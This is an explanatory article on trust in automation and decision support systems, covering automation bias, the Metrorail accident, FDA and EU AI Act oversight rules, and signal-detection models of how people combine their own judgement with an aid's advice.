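# Trust in Automation and the Safety and Performance Case for Decision Support Systems

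## What decision support systems are and how people's use of them is described

A decision support system is a computer system that gives information, warnings, diagnoses or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Researchers often call it an aid. Pilots, air traffic controllers, plant operators and doctors all use aids, and the organisations that buy them expect work to become safer and better. Whether it does depends a good deal on how well users act on good advice and reject bad advice. Researchers in human factors, a field between psychology and engineering that studies people working with machines, have studied this for about half a century.

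Decision support systems are a type of automation, which Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". This definition covers warning lights as well as autopilots that hold an aircraft's altitude. Definitions of decision support vary. IISE's industrial engineering glossary, *Z94.9 Human Factors (Ergonomics) Engineering*, has separate entries for the "advisory system", which recommends courses of action to an operator, and the alarm, which only indicates that something has departed from its expected state. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) defines decision support more broadly, as anything that provides information, recommendations or predictions to help someone decide. The broader definition is more useful because people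 can rely too heavily on alarms as well as recommendations.

In air traffic control, a conflict alert uses radar data to project aircraft paths and warns the controller when two aircraft are likely to pass too close. The controller decides which one to turn, if either. In medicine, a prescribing program compares a new drug with those a patient already takes and warns the doctor of dangerous combinations. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a much-used laboratory simulation of process control, in which participants supervise the life-support system of a space capsule. When a valve sticks or leaks, an aid names the fault, and the participant can check the diagnosis against tank readings, flow meters and history graphs before ordering a repair. If the participant orders the wrong repair, the fault remains and they have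 to keep controlling the system by hand.

Research on how people use automation grew out of a gap in engineering. Automation began around the 1940s and spread with cheap computers in the 1960s and 1970s, according to the engineer Thomas Sheridan (Sheridan, in *Automation*), who lists medical diagnosis by computer among its early disappointments. The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley observed in 1997 that most writing on the subject dealt with sensors, controls and software. Meanwhile, people in cockpits and control rooms now had to watch a machine and step in when it failed, a job nobody had designed. In her classic 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the work left to people could be harder than the work they had done before.

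### Four stages of a task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) aims to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. It starts from the premise that automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work. The model divides a task into four stages that follow the order in which a person handles information: acquiring it, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A machine can take over all or part of any stage.

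For example, a patient's blood pressure may fall during the night after an operation. At the first stage, a bedside monitor collects the readings and alerts the nurse to abnormal ones. At the second stage, a program combines the readings with laboratory results and diagnoses a condition such as sepsis. At the third stage, software recommends a specific drug and dose. At the fourth stage, an infusion pump delivers the drug into the patient's vein.

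A system is decision support as long as a person makes the decision. A program that proposes a dose for a doctor to order is decision support. The pump that delivers the dose is automation too, but it carries out a decision already made. If the pump calculates a new dose and gives it without approval, it is controlling the treatment rather than supporting a decision. Some designs are close to this boundary. Manzey and colleagues built three versions of their aid: one displayed a diagnosis, another added a list of actions for the operator to perform, and the last performed the actions itself once the operator had confirmed the diagnosis and the plan. Even with the last version, a person still decides, if only with a single click. They also describe an earlier aid, from a 2002 experiment, that acted unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. Because that design treats silence as consent,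 it is hard to say that the operator makes the decision.

The amount the machine does within a stage is its level of automation. Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-step scale of levels in 1978. Low on the scale, the computer offers the human a selection of options. Higher up, it chooses one and may carry it out unless the human objects, and at the top it works alone. The level at one stage does not determine the level at the next. A hospital could automate diagnosis completely and leave treatment to the physician, or let a physician's own diagnosis trigger an automatic choice of treatment.

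Researchers combine stage and level into a single ranking, the degree of automation, which rises with a higher level or a later stage. An alarm that identifies the specific problem ranks above a master alarm that signals only that something is wrong, and below a system that also advises on the response. The ranking has no unit, and it cannot order two systems when one has highly automated diagnosis but no advice and the other has rudimentary diagnosis and a few hints about treatment.

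Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to David Kaber, agree that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They describe a frustrating gap between the models' predictions and what happens in real workplaces. The scheme's four stages remain a good way to describe what an aid does, but whether they also predict what people will do with it is a disputed empirical question.

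### Counting right and wrong outputs

An aid that warns of a condition can be right or wrong both when it gives a warning and when it doesn't. In an invented example, a hospital runs a sepsis alert on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis.

| | Sepsis present (50) | Sepsis absent (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Aid warns | Hit: 45 | False alarm: 95 |
| Aid stays silent | Miss: 5 | Correct rejection: 855 |

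Reliability is the share of all cases in which the aid's output is correct. It equals hits plus correct rejections divided by the total, which here is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. But only 45 of the 140 warnings are true, about one in three, so a nurse who answers them all will mostly find no sepsis. An alert that never sounded would have a reliability of 95%, because it would be wrong only about the 50 patients who have sepsis. Reliability counts misses and false alarms equally, and when the condition is rare, it depends mostly on the results for patients who don't have it. Any claim that an aid is "90% reliable" should therefore come with the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.

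The same grid can describe how a person responds to advice, but its terms then have different meanings. In an experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from a recommender that was right 75% of the time. A hit meant accepting correct advice, and a correct rejection meant rejecting incorrect advice. A student who accepted every recommendation would have a perfect hit rate but no correct rejections, and would choose the right vehicle in 150 missions. To do better, a student would have to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

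### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard terms for what goes right and wrong when people use automation come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review. Their examples and those of later writers often involve machines that control something directly, but the terms also apply to systems that give advice.

Use means voluntarily switching automation on or off while working with it. On Washington's Metrorail, for example, trains could drive themselves while the operator watched, or the operator could take over. A manager told accident investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that for years controllers had told operators to drive by hand above ground in bad weather (NTSB, *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train*, 1996).

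Misuse is relying on automation when one should not. Lee and See open their review with the case of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Disuse is the neglect or rejection of automation that would help. In January 1987, a Conrail freight train and an Amtrak passenger train collided at Chase, Maryland. Somebody had muted a whistle in the freight locomotive that was meant to alert the crew to changes in the cab signals, and investigators listed this among the contributing factors (NTSB's *Rear-end Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94, the Colonial* (1988)). Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, and they partly blame designers who set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the hazard is. The sepsis table illustrates this problem.

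Abuse differs from the other categories because the people at fault are designers and managers. They automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, and leave the operator whatever work remains. Metrorail is again an example. On 17 November 1995 the control centre's superintendent issued a notice that forbade manual driving except in an emergency. Managers had tried automatic running in bad weather only in a few undocumented trials, and the transit authority's safety office was not involved in the change. Trains had overrun station platforms 14 times in the first seventeen days of that month. In the remaining thirteen days they did so 49 times, although less rain and snow fell. One month's count is weak evidence that the change made overruns more common, but management regarded overruns as an inconvenience to passengers.

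On the night of 6 January 1996 it snowed, and trains began to miss their stopping points. A controller recalled asking the superintendent several times to let operators drive manually, and being refused. Train T-111 then overran Rockville station by one car. Because that car was outside the station limits, the train lost the speed setting it had received there, and the control system defaulted to a limit of 75 mph instead of the usual maximum of 59. The operator reported this limit by radio, and the controller told the operator to stay in automatic mode. The train ran through Shady Grove, the last station on the line, and struck a standing train about 470 feet beyond the platform, killing the operator.

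Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse leads to misuse and disuse. The superintendent's testimony fits the link between abuse and misuse. He told investigators that at the time he had "100 percent confidence in the system".

Tatasciore and colleagues apply the terms to single decisions, defining misuse as accepting incorrect advice and disuse as rejecting correct advice. This makes misuse and disuse easy to score in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the answer, but it changes what the terms mean. A technician who follows an aid that is right 99 times in 100, and who has no other way to check it, is using it sensibly by the older definition but misuses it by the newer one the one time it is wrong. A high count of "misuse" in an experiment therefore does not prove that the participants were careless.

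### Trust and reliance

Lee and See distinguish between trust and reliance, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and reliance as the behaviour of depending on the aid. They borrow a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. An operator who trusts a system may therefore still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

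People may also rely on automation they do not trust. The Metrorail controller who kept asking for manual driving plainly doubted automatic running in the snow, but the trains stayed in automatic because his superiors had forbidden anything else. Anyone who had measured only behaviour that night would have recorded full reliance and might have inferred full trust. Parasuraman and Riley name workload and risk alongside trust as influences on whether people use automation, and they warn that interactions among these influences and large differences between individuals make use hard to predict. High trust scores on a questionnaire are therefore only weak evidence that staff will follow a new aid, and weaker evidence that they will follow it at the right moments.

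### Performance and safety

People who argue for a decision aid tend to promise that it will improve both performance and safety. Performance covers accuracy, speed, workload and output, which researchers can measure quickly in ordinary work. Safety concerns serious harm, which is rare. An aid can improve average performance and still make serious harm more likely, because few of the cases that make up the average are ones in which people die.

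In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder published an experiment on decision aids for aircraft icing, which Manzey and colleagues summarise. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane call for different, partly opposite, responses, so a pilot has to know which it is. One aid indicated only where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Pilots with either aid made considerably more correct decisions than pilots with none when the aid was right, but did worse than them when it was wrong. Mostly, they had followed the wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Researchers call this automation bias, the use of an aid's output in place of one's own checking. Whether the aid was right or wrong mattered more when it also recommended a response.

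The net effect depends on how often the aid errs and on what happens when it does. Suppose, again with invented figures, that unaided crews mishandle 100 of 1,000 icing encounters and that two of those mistakes end in serious harm. An accurate aid cuts the mistakes to 40. If its errors cluster in severe and unusual ice, where a wrong response is hardest to recover from, four of the 40 might end in serious harm. Accuracy would then rise from 90% to 96% while serious harm doubled. The experiment measured decisions, not accidents, so it cannot show that any real icing aid has this effect. It does show that pilots with an aid can do worse than pilots without one when the aid fails, and an average over all cases will hide this if such failures are rare.

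## The case for introducing decision support, and what regulators ask of it

The usual case for introducing an aid has four premises:

1. People make errors in the task, or have more work than they can handle.
2. The aid does part of the task better than they do.
3. They will take its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.
4. New kinds of error will not cancel the gain, and the organisation will not spend it on higher output.

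If all four are true, safety and performance improve. An organisation can check some of this before buying the aid by counting its staff's errors and running the aid on old cases, but it cannot learn from these checks what staff will do with the advice.

### What the people who introduce aids hope for

EUROCONTROL, the agency that coordinates air traffic management in Europe, expected computer tools for controllers to become a major part of its future systems. In *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) advised the agency's project staff on designing these tools. They wrote that "we want controllers to use automation support" when it is useful and reliable. The guidelines were part of a larger project to build a toolkit for assessing how new systems affect controllers' performance, efficiency and safety.

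Earlier evaluations gave less attention to how much controllers trusted a tool. The UK's short-term conflict alert entered service in March 1996 after extensive trials. According to Kelly and colleagues, the word "trust" does not appear in any of the reports on such alerts. The reports cover the alert's effectiveness as a safety net, training, displays, and above all nuisance alerts, which are technically correct but useless because the controller has already acted.

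Managers seem to have worried more about disuse than misuse. In a survey by the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, which Kelly and colleagues also describe, managers tended to expect that controllers would distrust new decision aids and fail to learn them. But more than 60% of the controllers rejected the statement that they did not trust new air traffic control technology. The survey measured attitudes, so it doesn't show how controllers would have used a tool that was sometimes wrong.

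In American medicine, the aims of decision support appear in guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and some software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs the FDA regards as devices. The full text, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), describes software meant to "enhance, inform and/or influence a health care decision". Some of its examples concern safety, such as warnings of dangerous drug combinations. Others concern thoroughness or cost, such as reminders of overdue screening and notices that a doctor has ordered the same test twice.

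For industry, Manzey and colleagues, whose examples include diagnostic aids for process control, write that designers of aids usually want to make the system more reliable and productive and to reduce the user's workload. This is a summary by researchers rather than a plant owner's business case, but it presents lower workload as a goal in itself, which the aviation and medical statements emphasise less. Somebody will decide how to use the time that lower workload frees.

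### Do the premises hold?

People make errors in most of the work for which decision aids exist. The error rate still needs to be measured, because it limits how much an aid can help. If staff mishandle 2% of cases, a perfect aid can prevent only those errors, and an imperfect one can add new ones.

Overload is a more awkward justification for decision support than error, because evidence that staff are overloaded is also a reason to doubt that they will catch the aid's mistakes. According to the FDA guidance, automation bias increases when a situation calls for urgent action, because the user has too little time to consider other information. A nurse with too many patients has the most to gain from a sepsis alert but less time than others to check it.

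The premise that the aid does part of the task better is the easiest to test, since a developer can run the software on stored cases and count how many it gets right. But an aid may do well on the patients in its test data and badly on those at another hospital, so the FDA recommends that developers describe the data to help clinicians judge whether the patients in it resemble their own. An aid can also have a high overall score and still add nothing, if it gets right only the cases that staff already get right.

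Buyers and developers usually assume that users will sort good advice from bad. One reason is that testing people is harder than testing software alone, because it means giving them wrong advice on purpose, in realistic conditions and often enough to measure the result. The assumption also seems to follow from the users' expertise, since a doctor ought to recognise a bad recommendation. And because the person formally makes the decision, an organisation can attribute a wrongly accepted recommendation to human error rather than to the aid. The European Union's data protection supervisor describes many common assumptions about how people monitor decision-making systems as overly optimistic (EDPS, 2025).

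The argument is also in tension with itself, because it justifies decision support by the errors people make in a task but relies on the same people to notice when a machine gets that task wrong. The best reply is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In the simulated space capsule that Manzey and colleagues used, an operator could confirm most diagnoses by opening two to four readings.

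But people do not always check an aid's advice, even when they can. Manzey and colleagues report two earlier experiments with the same kind of simulation, in which the aid at some point gave a wrong diagnosis. In one experiment 21% of participants followed it, and in the other 75% did. Most of these participants had not properly verified the diagnosis, although the information was available to them, and few of those who checked everything necessary made the error. The tendency to skip checks was stronger among people who had never seen the aid fail. The two figures are too far apart for either to serve as an estimate for a real control room.

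People also reject good advice. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students at Cameron University to look for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they learned why the aid might err. That explanation also raised their trust when the aid didn't deserve it. Dzindolet and colleagues studied reliance because a dramatic increase in automation had not brought a comparable improvement in performance, and misuse and disuse were plausible reasons. The case for decision support assumes that people accept good advice and reject bad advice, and research on reliance largely aims to find out when they do.

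The aid may introduce new errors even if staff use it well. The FDA guidance describes errors of commission, in which a person follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because nothing prompted them to. Someone working without an aid can also miss a problem, but not because they took the lack of an alert to mean there wasn't one.

The organisation may also use the gain to increase output. Suppose, with invented figures, that a control centre handles 10,000 flights a month and makes ten serious errors. An aid cuts the rate to eight per 10,000 flights. Managers see that controllers have time to spare and raise traffic to 12,500 flights a month. Each flight is now safer, but the centre still makes ten serious errors a month. Anyone who proposes an aid on the grounds of "improved safety" should therefore specify whether they mean safety per flight or in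 total. The extra traffic also leaves controllers less time to check the aid, so the lower error rate may not last.

### The substitution argument

A more general objection is that the four premises assume a machine can take over a function that a person performs badly while the rest of the job stays the same. In 2002 Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who both study safety in complex systems, criticized this idea as the "substitution myth". They argued that a computer introduced to offset a human weakness also changes the work, and that people develop new strengths and weaknesses that designers often fail to foresee.

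The EUROCONTROL guidelines contain both views. Kelly and colleagues adopt a definition of automation as a device or system that performs a function a human operator used to perform, which is close to pure substitution. Their own example goes beyond substitution. Controllers traditionally track each flight on a paper strip, and Kelly and colleagues count electronic strips as automation because replacing the paper changes how functions such as coordination between neighbouring sectors are divided between people and machines. A sharper radar screen would not count if the controller's tasks stayed the same.

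The wider project also listed changes that go beyond any one function. Team roles and communication patterns shift, some skills decay while the job starts to require others, and the work becomes less physical and involves more watching and thinking. Controllers must also be able to recover safely when the automated system fails. Kelly and colleagues point to aircraft cockpits, where neglecting such factors could lead to what they call "automation-assisted accidents".

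If the substitution argument is right, nobody can predict an aid's effect by subtracting the errors it would have caught from the old error rate, because the aid changes the job on which that rate was measured. A forecast would need evidence from people doing the new job with the aid, including when the aid is wrong.

Defenders of automation can reply that the systems organisations put into service usually improve routine work or reduce the effort it takes, since few organisations would otherwise keep paying for them. Laboratory results also support this view. In the first of Manzey and colleagues' experiments, with 56 engineering students, aids improved performance on the main and secondary tasks and lowered reported workload compared with manual control.

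This reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks that changing work must make it worse. But organisations choose systems for benefits they can see, and a rare failure may not occur during a trial. The reply is therefore compatible with the substitution argument, and only results from workplaces that have introduced the systems can show how often the routine gain outweighs the other effects.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

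The European Union has made part of the assumption about users a legal duty. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text of the AI Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

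Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware that they may follow the output automatically or too readily. Article 14 calls this tendency automation bias and warns of it especially in decision support. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

None of this applies yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were late.

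| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as education or credit scoring (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, under listed EU product laws (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

The duty does not apply to systems on the market before these dates unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

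The 2026 regulation also changed the definition of a safety component, which now covers any component whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. According to the regulation's recitals, the provider determines the intended purpose, and a system that serves solely to assist users or optimise performance has no safety function. An aid for industrial or medical equipment may therefore fall under the high-risk rules if it is sold as a safety improvement, while a similar aid sold as a convenience may not, provided that its failure would not endanger people or property.

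The duty also varies by industry. For machinery, the Commission must write the Act's high-risk requirements into the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028. For medical devices, it may limit the Act's requirements where device law already covers them to an equal standard. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that a Commission proposal of December 2025 would go further and make device law the main framework for medical AI.

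Article 14 does not explicitly require evidence that people and the system perform well together, whereas the technical documentation must give the system's expected accuracy, including for specific groups of people. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, which is different from reducing it. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify, and meet it with a paragraph in the manual telling overseers that people tend to over-rely on machines.

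They argue for a stricter reading, in which somebody has to assess whether the measures worked, because oversight must be effective. This is difficult because providers control the interface and the instructions, while the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls much of what causes automation bias, such as workload, training and the pace of work. Another article obliges deployers to assign competent and trained overseers, but it does not mention automation bias. A provider who wants to avoid complaints could also go too far the other way and encourage overseers to distrust the system so much that they lose its benefits.

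Proving a breach would be hard. One bad decision seldom shows that a person was biased, since psychologists establish bias from many decisions, usually in experiments. The right answer is also often in dispute. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats selection as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%, and the overseer lets the result stand. The overseer may have deferred to the system, or may have reasonably judged the process fair because the difference was only one candidate. A court applying discrimination law might use neither standard. Experts could look for indirect signs, such as time stamps that show approvals too fast for anyone to have read the file.

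*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise concludes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight. A European standard may eventually supply a method. DIN, the German standards body, published a draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026. Its contents list has separate clauses for "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias", which together take up less than a page. DIN accepted public comments until 7 October 2026, so the wording could still change.

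An exemption leaves a further gap. A provider whose system falls under one of the listed uses can decide for itself that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it should not influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Article 14 then no longer applies, yet people may over-rely on a system that is only meant to support them, as Laux and Ruschemeier observe. The exemption is based on the assumption that people will review carefully, which Article 14 is supposed to secure.

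### The FDA and the basis of a recommendation

In the United States, where the FDA regulates medical devices, Congress in 2016 excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a device. To be excluded, a program must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions with recommendations. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

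Under the guidance, software that gives reviewable advice can therefore be exempt from device regulation. A program that checks prescriptions for drug interactions can qualify, but one that interprets a continuous stream of readings from a bedside monitor cannot, because the readings form a signal.

In the text that Innolitics reproduces, the FDA recommends ways to make independent review possible. Developers should identify the intended users and patients, specify the inputs and their required quality, and explain in plain language how the program reaches its recommendations. They should describe the data and the results of validation studies, and identify any patient groups for whom performance is untested or varies widely. For each patient, the program should flag what is missing or unexpected in the record. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

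The FDA does not consider software for critical, urgent decisions able to meet the review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the reasoning. For example, a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease may not be regulated as a device, while one that predicts a cardiac event within 24 hours still is. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the 2026 version of the guidance dropped most of the language that automatically disqualified software for urgent decisions under a separate criterion, which requires software to support decisions rather than direct them. Urgency now matters mainly under the review criterion, which seems the better place for it given the guidance's discussion of automation bias.

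Validation results describe the algorithm, so they provide little evidence of how well clinicians and the program perform together. In the guidance, the FDA adds that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the review criterion, but it does not ask them to compare clinicians' decisions with and without the program, or to measure what clinicians do when the program is wrong. The guidance also does not cover the evidence the FDA requires for software that does count as a device, so it does not show how strict the agency is with riskier products.

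The review criterion also has a weakness. It concerns whether a professional can examine the basis of a recommendation, but many participants in the capsule experiments followed the wrong diagnosis even though they could examine its basis.

### Flight deck certification

Aviation has a rule that comes closer to covering the joint performance of crew and equipment. Section 25.1302 of the US federal aviation regulations has applied to flight deck equipment in new designs of large aeroplanes since 2013. A manufacturer must show that trained, qualified crew members can safely perform all the tasks associated with the equipment, whether it is used alone or with other systems. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage errors reasonably expected in service.

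This rule covers the crew and the equipment together. The makers of an icing aid like those in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment would have to show that crews can handle an icing encounter with the aid in the cockpit. Proving that the aid usually identifies the ice correctly would not be enough. But the rule does not limit how often crews may follow a wrong recommendation, and it does not require a comparison with crews who have no aid, the comparison that revealed the problem in that experiment.

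The EU's AI Act adds little to this directly, since Article 14 does not apply to aircraft. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Those rules will determine how much of the duty on automation bias applies in the cockpit.

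## How human judgement and machine advice combine

Someone using a decision aid must reach one answer on each case from two opinions, their own and the aid's. Psychologists have worked out how accurate that answer could be if the person combined the two as well as possible, so experiments can measure how far people fall short of that, as well as whether the aid helps. On average, people with an aid do better than people without one, but worse than they would if they always followed whichever is more accurate, their own judgement or the aid's.

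### Signal detection theory

The calculations use signal detection theory, which describes how people and machines decide whether something is present when the evidence is ambiguous. For example, an airport screener looks for knives in X-ray images of bags. Bags with knives look more suspicious on average, but not always, because a knife seen edge-on may hardly show and a harmless metal object may resemble a blade. The screener has to choose a response criterion, the strength of evidence at which they will report a knife. With a lower criterion, they find more knives but also stop more harmless bags.

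Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence from cases with a signal and from cases without one, in standard deviations. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, give the usual formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. A screener who flags 77% of the knives and 23% of the harmless bags has a d′ of 0.75 − (−0.75), or 1.5. If the same screener lowers the criterion until they flag half of the harmless bags, they will catch 93% of the knives, but d′ will still be 1.5 because they are more willing to report a knife but no better at recognising one. A separate measure, c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], describes this willingness. It is 0 for a neutral criterion and negative for someone who tends to report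 a signal.

Decision aids also have a d′. The hypothetical sepsis alert from the opening section, with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate, has a d′ of 2.56 regardless of how common sepsis is.

### The contingent criterion model

Many aids give only a yes or a no. The standard account of how people use such aids is the contingent criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin published in 1985. In this model the aid answers first, and the person then examines the evidence for themselves. They use a lower criterion if the aid's answer was yes and a higher one if it was no. The best setting is

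β = [1 − p(signal | advice)] / p(signal | advice)

where p(signal | advice) is the probability of a signal given the aid's answer. β is the number of times likelier the evidence must be with a signal present than without one before the person should report a signal. The formula assumes that misses and false alarms are equally bad.

In the sepsis example, 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. With no alert system, β is 950/50, or 19. With the system, β falls to 95/45, or about 2, after a warning and rises to 855/5, or 171, without one. A nurse should therefore need much less evidence of sepsis after a warning, but still some. Since missing sepsis is worse than checking a healthy patient, nurses should in practice use lower values in all three cases.

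The joint hit rate is a mixture of the person's hit rates after a yes and after a no:

joint hit rate = H(aid) × H(person after yes) + [1 − H(aid)] × H(person after no)

The joint false alarm rate has the same form, with false alarm rates in place of hit rates.

Suppose a person with a d′ of 1.5 works with an aid whose d′ is 2.95. Neither is biased, their errors are independent, and half of the cases contain a signal. Alone, the person is right 77% of the time and the aid 93%. After a yes from the aid, β should be 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. The supplement *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* converts this into a cutoff by dividing its natural logarithm by the person's d′, which gives −1.72. The person should overrule a yes only if their own evidence is more than 1.7 standard deviations below the neutral point. In 1,000 cases, they would correct about 12 of the aid's 70 errors and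 overturn about 6 of its 930 correct answers. Perfect use of the advice would produce about five more correct answers than the aid gives alone.

### Rival models

People could do better if the aid also reported how strong its evidence was. They could then average its evidence with their own. If the weights are a₁ and a₂ and the errors are independent, the average has a sensitivity of

d′ = (a₁d′₁ + a₂d′₂) / √(a₁² + a₂²)

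The combined d′ is highest when each party's weight is proportional to its own d′, which researchers call optimal weighting. It then equals √(d′₁² + d′₂²). With equal weights, the combined d′ is (d′₁ + d′₂)/√2, which is lower unless the two parties are equally sensitive.

Other models describe cruder strategies. In one, the person always relies on either their own judgement or the aid, whichever is more sensitive. In probability matching, they follow the aid in a random share of cases equal to its reliability, here 93%, and otherwise use their own judgement. In the coin flip model, they keep their answer when the aid agrees and choose at random between the two answers when it disagrees.

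| Strategy | Joint d′ in the example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 3.31 | 95.1% |
| Equal weighting | 3.15 | 94.2% |
| Best contingent criterion | 3.03 | 93.5% |
| Deferring to the aid | 2.95 | 93.0% |
| Probability matching | 2.80 | 91.9% |
| Coin flip | 2.09 | 85.2% |

With such a good aid, the person can raise accuracy by two percentage points at most, but can easily lower it by eight. The potential gain is larger when the person and the aid are equally good. If both had a d′ of 1.5, optimal weighting would raise accuracy from 77% to 86%.

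Bartlett and McCarley also consider a rule that reports a signal if either the person or the machine does. In the example, it would catch 98% of the signals but raise a false alarm in 28% of the other cases. Its overall accuracy is only 85%, so it makes sense mainly where a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

### Experiments with an aid of known accuracy

To find out which model people resemble, Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments at Flinders University in Australia, with 36 to 40 participants in each. Participants sorted speckled images by whether blue or orange was the dominant colour. Each pixel had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour, which made the task hard. After practice, everyone judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93% of the time. They knew this figure, and they learned after every image whether they had been right.

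In the first experiment, the aid named a colour and gave a number for the strength of its evidence. In the second, it only named a colour. In the third, it gave the number again, and participants gained points for correct answers and lost points for errors.

The results hardly differed. Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the aid, but they would have reached 93% by always following its advice. Across all three experiments, their sensitivity (d′) was 0.29 lower than if they had deferred to the more accurate of the two, person or aid, and 1.00 lower than under optimal weighting. It was 0.27 higher than the coin flip model predicts and closest to what probability matching predicts.

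Participants seem to have moved their criterion in the right direction but too little. After a yes from the aid, the average criterion (c) was −0.54 when the best value was −1.19, and after a no the shortfall was about as large. They were probably not matching probabilities, because someone who follows an aid 93% of the time has a much stronger bias towards its answer than the data showed. A model in which people defer to the aid on a random share of disagreements fitted the data equally well, but only if that share varied between people from almost never to almost always.

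In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) compared the two explanations using judgements of numerical readings at two levels of difficulty. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people sometimes shift their criterion too little and sometimes just defer to the aid. If so, persuading people to trust an aid more won't be enough to fix the problem, because in some cases they already accept its answer without weighing it.

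The strength number also made no difference. Participants could have followed a simple rule, such as accepting the aid's answer when the number was high and trusting their own eyes when it was low. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that participants ignored the number to save effort. People may also reject good advice because they are too confident in their own judgement. They can combine opinions better than this when they work with each other. McCarley (2020) reports in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* that pairs of human collaborators were substantially more efficient than people working with an aid.

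As decision aids become more accurate, their users fall further short of the best achievable performance. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021) tested aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. The two better aids improved performance and the 60% aid did not. But relative to the best achievable result, people were nearly optimal with the 60% aid and highly inefficient with the other two. They generally gave advice too little weight, which mattered less with the 60% aid because its advice deserved little weight. Developers who make an aid more accurate should therefore expect its users' decisions to improve by only part of that gain.

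The coloured images were artificial, but more realistic tasks have not produced better results. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), participants searched X-ray images for a knife with an aid that was 93% reliable. The experimenters varied the timing of the advice, the frequency of knives and participants' certainty about the target. In every condition, performance was closest to the coin flip model's prediction.

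Face matching gave a similar result with a better aid. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) asked online participants in the UK whether two photographs showed the same person. Their simulated system followed the decisions of a real facial recognition network, except for a few planned errors. In the first experiment, the system was right on 97.6% of pairs, and participants knew this. Their accuracy rose from 75% alone to 83% with the system. They would have scored about 86% if they had flipped a coin each time they disagreed with the system.

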